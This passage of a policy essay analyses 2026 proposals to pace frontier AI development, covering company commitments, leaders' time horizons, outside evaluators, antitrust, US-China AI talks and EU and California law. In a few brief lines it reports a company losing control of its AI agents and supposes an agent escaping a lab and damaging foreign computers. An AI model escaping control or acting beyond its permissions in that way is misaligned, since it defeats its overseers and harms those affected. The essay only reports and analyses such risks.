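On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law to pace it instead. He also listed what Anthropic was already doing. The table compares the two, drawing on Freedom Bunker and on a Reuters report, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*:

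| | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants the law to require of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new frontier model helps to build later ones | 14 days | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Large training runs | Risk assessments, and a delay of at least six weeks to the next run | Risk assessment before every run |
| New frontier models | No general release until Anthropic gets better at spotting misuse | Mandatory testing, with power to block a release |
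| Outside evaluators | Already at work | Evaluators inside every frontier company |

The first row gives an unusually direct measure of how much a company's restraint depends on its rivals. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that dangerous models are six generations away. Anthropic's rule would then delay them by at most 84 days, and the proposed law by 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Both figures overstate the real delay, because work on the next model can continue without using the newest one.

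The six-week delay is also small, and it was partly offset. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research had continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also kept selling new models in the autumn. "We called for pacing, not pausing," one of its executives told CNBC.

A few hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published its own, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI should surpass people. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold, and common standards would ensure that careful companies didn't lose out to careless ones. This offer, too, depends on rivals. Altman and Brockman also rejected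 the idea of a race with a single winner, which matters because restraint is hardest to sustain when one company can win everything.

### What shortens and lengthens leaders' horizons

No published study appears to have measured whether the horizons of AI leaders affect their willingness to slow down. Their shares, votes and forecasts are documented, but any effect on their decisions is inference. Only about five companies can be compared, and they differ in many ways besides their leaders' horizons.

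Share listings are the usual reason for expecting company leaders to have short horizons. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations), Martin writes that the companies seem to see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma". He argues that investors' reactions would push a company to move fast even if its leaders sincerely wanted to slow down. AI shares fell in the days after the September essay.

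But OpenAI postponed its listing, which Altman attributed in September to safety concerns. A leader interested only in an early payout wouldn't have done that. The delay may also have made commercial sense, since investors are less likely to back a company that has just lost control of its agents.

Anthropic listed on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share. Its prospectus had already disclosed that it was postponing a training run by more than a month, so investors knew before they bought. When Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, the shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, he held about 245 million shares at the end of September, including some options. If he still held them all, the rise was worth roughly $1.8 billion to him on paper. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, as Tech Trenches points out,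 so the rise isn't evidence that investors welcomed the delay, but there is also no sign that they punished it.

It is also unclear whether a short horizon would make an AI company's leader more or less willing to slow down. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, brings in no revenue until the finished model is on sale. A chief executive who cared only about the next few months might postpone it and keep releasing finished models, much as executives elsewhere cut research as their shares vest. Anthropic released two models on 9 November, ten days before it listed. Its hold on the general release of newer models is better evidence of patience, because holding back a release reduces sales sooner than postponing pretraining does.

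Employees have shares too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he gave up money to speak out. His case shows that equity does not always keep people quiet, but news reports can't show how often it does, because anyone who kept quiet for that reason would not have appeared in them.

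Control of the company may affect its leaders' horizons more than their shares do. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share, with one vote for each founder who remains. A separate trust elects most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes this as insulation from investor pressure. Investors who disliked a slowdown could not vote the founders out, which should lengthen the founders' horizons. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

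Yet founder control doesn't predict what leaders do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traces parts of Anthropic's structure to Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies, but Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg gave three different answers in September. Secure leaders can be patient, but they may use that patience to race. They are also harder to hold to a promise, since in McGillivray and Smith's model the fear of losing office keeps leaders honest.

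### When leaders think the end is near

The belief that decisive AI is close could shorten horizons more than any stock market listing. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this the core of its business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

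Suppose a leader thinks there is an even chance each year that the race will end, and values next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's. The yearly δ is then 0.45, instead of 0.9 if the race had no end in sight. The table shows how long a rival's defection could stay hidden before restraint stopped being worthwhile:

| Temptation gain | No end in sight | Even chance each year that the race ends |
|---|---|---|
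| g = 0.5 | 10.4 years | 16 months |
| g = 1 | 6.6 years | 10 months |
| g = 2 | 3.8 years | 6 months |

These figures assume that being ahead when the race ends brings no extra reward. If it does, the tolerable lag is shorter. If the end is more likely to be a disaster for everyone, the leader has another reason to hold back. The same belief about when the race will end can therefore favour either racing or holding back.

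### Evaluators as a way to see sooner

A leader who expects the race to end soon can still cooperate if defections are detected quickly, which is the best argument for outside evaluators. Amodei calls these evaluators the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report, says the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They could see a secret training run months before its product reached the market.

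Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In November METR reported that, with help from AI, Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before. Rivals would want to know this. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the companies have given evaluators less access than they promised in order to protect trade secrets.

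Evaluators shorten the detection lag only if their findings reach the other companies. They could probably share those findings without revealing secrets, by confirming only whether a company had kept to a stated limit. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders currently can't check even Anthropic's six-week delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original date. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that until companies make their commitments firm and public, auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

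OpenAI has published its progress on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, although the figures are commercially sensitive. If all developers did this, each could follow the others' progress without an inspector. In an interview reported in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman said that companies don't understand enough about one another's development practices.

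### Antitrust law and the charge of a cartel

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply. A joint promise to train models more slowly could look like such an agreement, however good the reason. A company may slow down on its own and say so publicly, but it risks breaking the law if it negotiates a matching slowdown with a rival. The law therefore favours the kind of pledge the companies have made, announced separately and conditional on what others do, over a binding contract. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption to work on safety, which is true of the evaluators but not obviously true of a shared limit on training speed.

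Several critics think legal suspicion of such agreements is justified. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set the limits for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown. A leader gains if all companies slow down together, because it stays ahead. Amodei's wording lends itself to this reading, since he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

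Only some of the proposals favour incumbents. Compulsory audits and risk reports cost a small developer about as much as a large one, so they protect companies that can easily pay. A 60 to 90 day wait for models that advance the frontier would mainly delay the leading developer, and could erase most of its lead if American developers are only a few months apart. A company that wanted only to protect its position would ask for the audits and reports but not the wait.

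## Governments: AI talks, AI laws and the horizons of political leaders

Amodei's third step was cooperation between governments, including China's. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had several chances to start on it in 2026. They met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Axelrod and Keohane thought that regular meetings help rivals cooperate, because each side can count on another round. These meetings have given the two governments ways to talk about AI but have not limited how fast either may develop it.

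### What the leaders agreed

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* attributes an agreement to communicate better about AI risks to the May and September summits together, but the specific arrangements date from September. That month Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first AI dialogue (United Daily News, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). They held it during a round of trade talks, and China's commerce ministry treats it as part of the trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Linking the two gives both sides more to lose by walking out, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs could end the AI talks.

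At the September summit, the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Each government then published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September texts, and the table sets them beside what each side reported after Shenzhen:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
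| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, AI in general | Trump announced "joint guardrails" | Closer coordination against safety risks, with AI under human control |
| Shenzhen, military AI | No major operation without a human involved, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The disagreement is trivial, but it is a reason for caution about the American claims in the bottom two rows, which rest on what Trump and Bessent told reporters.

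Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

### Shenzhen and after

Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said in New York that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This was a hope for the talks, whereas both sides had already agreed to the warning channel, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

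The leaders met on 19 November. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that they would draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries. It also reported that Xi called for coordination on AI safety, but did not mention the dialogue, the channel or testing methods.

Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC the next day. Neither government put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, compares it to Xi's November 2024 agreement with Joe Biden that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The understanding Bessent described covers more kinds of operation than that agreement. In late November, TechRadar's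 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

Trump announced the "joint guardrails" on 20 November without saying what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. These positions are compatible if he wants an understanding with Xi but no rules that other countries help to write. The guardrails may also come to nothing. The two governments scheduled the second session of the dialogue for 27 November, but it is not clear whether it took place.

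### What talking can and cannot do

The warning channel could help with the problem in Green and Porter's model, where firms start price wars because they can't tell cheating from bad luck. For example, if an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and damaged American computers, Washington might mistake the accident for an attack. A prompt call from Beijing could prevent retaliation if Washington believed it.

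In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, if two developers disagree about the risk, the more optimistic one can determine what both do. Exchanging testing methods would let officials in both countries run the same tests, and if they saw the same dangerous results, the optimists might change their minds.

Neither arrangement would help one government discover that the other was secretly training a more powerful model. The channel depends on each side reporting its own accidents, and the leaders have announced nothing like inspections or Amodei's outside evaluators. The military understanding is even harder to check. A commander who approves every strike a machine recommends is formally involved in the decision, and a rival could not easily tell this from real judgment. VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, as saying that China's army has sought to use AI to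 act faster than its opponents. If speed wins battles, both armies have a reason to reduce the human role.

### How long each leader has left

Trump leaves office in January 2029, and the constitution bars him from being elected again. A president who cared only about his own term would lose nothing by violating an agreement if the other side discovered it after he had left. If a secret project took one year to discover, he could safely start one from January 2028, and if it took two years, from January 2027. The other side can work this out too, so it has less reason to hold back in the meantime.

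Xi, who is 73, has no fixed date for leaving office, because China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018. Suppose he values next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's and expects to rule indefinitely. With a temptation gain of 1, he would keep to an agreement as long as violations were detected within 6.6 years. If he also sees a one in ten chance each year of losing power through age, illness or politics, the limit falls to 3.3 years. On either assumption, his horizon is longer than Trump's.

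These numbers apply to leaders who don't care what happens after they leave office, and few leaders are like that. Trump may care about his reputation or his party, and the two countries will still be dealing with each other in February 2029. But he tied the relationship to himself and Xi when he told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports the remark and quotes economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who calls Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping further export controls. If cooperation does depend on the two men, both know when it will end, because Trump's term limit shortens Xi's game as well as his own.

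Elections to Congress come every two years, so many of its members have a shorter horizon than either leader. The Republicans lost ground in the November 2026 midterms, but Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that this had not changed Trump's basic approach to China (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

A short horizon need not make Congress the least willing to slow AI development, because voters' resentment of AI could push politicians with short horizons towards restraint. Senators close to an election turned against freer trade, probably because some of their voters resented it. KJZZ reports that voters in both parties opposed unrestricted growth of data centres. After the elections Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and wrote that it "can't wait until 2027".

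### Who moved first

If the side with the shorter horizon defects first, the United States should have been first to break an agreement. Neither government has promised to slow its AI development, so there is no agreement on that to break. The nearest test is the trade truce, which the two governments extended to 10 January 2027.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. On 24 November Beijing extended its pause on export curbs for some critical minerals going to the United States. The next day a Chinese spokesman responded to a Bloomberg report that Washington planned new tariffs on Chinese goods, according to The Business Times' *China dismisses US tariff prospect as 'political manoeuvring'*.

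The United States tightened its restrictions while China held back, which appears to fit the prediction. But the tariffs would restore Trump's second-term duties to around 20 percent, a level that Beijing has called consistent with the truce, so even China might not count them as a violation. American limits on chip sales to China began under Biden in 2022, and it is hard to explain a policy kept up by two presidents from rival parties by one president's term limit.

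The chip rule also wasn't clearly one leader's choice. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had favoured selling chips to China. The rule also came amid a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese agent. China had a reason for restraint other than patience. Bessent says it is ordering few of the chips it can still buy and is trying to make its own, so a quiet year may help it catch up. The record is too short, and open to too many other explanations, to support the horizon theory.

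### Perhaps neither wants to slow down

A simpler explanation for the missing limits is that both governments prefer to race. After the calls for restraint in September, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering to help the United States. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the new dialogue must not drift towards global governance (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump said on 20 November that "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, 2026, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*).

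If each government would rather both race than both slow down, the game is Deadlock, like a single round of Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Patience can't produce restraint in that game, because neither side wants mutual restraint. The agreements so far are consistent with this, since a warning channel and a rule about military decisions do nothing to slow development. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

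This is the better account of 2026, but preferences can change. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, and two months later he announced joint ones. He had less time left in office by then, so a longer horizon can't explain the shift, but fear might. KJZZ reports that he was under pressure from growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. A serious enough accident could make both governments want a slowdown, and their leaders' horizons would then start to matter.

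### Laws that stay when leaders leave

The Senate has not approved any of the 2026 arrangements on AI as a treaty, so the next president could ignore them. A law takes more people to undo, and a legislature has to repeal it in public, which gives other countries notice of the change.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the part of the EU's AI Act (2024) that covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or order a company to withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The next commissioners will inherit these powers, and removing them would require the Commission to propose it and the European Parliament and member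 governments to agree.

The same Act shows that a law's deadlines can change while it remains in force. Its duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved them to December 2027, the National Law Review reported, and gave makers of products that contain high-risk AI until August 2028. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, arguing that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act did not bind the EU to its own timetable, but companies and other governments had eight months' notice that it might change.

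California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It does not expire when Gavin Newsom, the governor who signed it, reaches his term limit in January 2027. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

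A company can still lower its own standards if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, and nothing in the law prevented this. The law does have penalties, unlike the White House accord. But Congress could override the law, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

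Both laws mainly bind companies, but a rival government would worry most about secret state projects. The AI Act exempts military and national security uses, and California can't regulate the Pentagon. China can also bind its companies by law, but no independent court or legislature could hold its leaders to a rule they no longer wanted. So although Xi may have a longer horizon than an American president, he may find it harder to make a promise that binds his successor.
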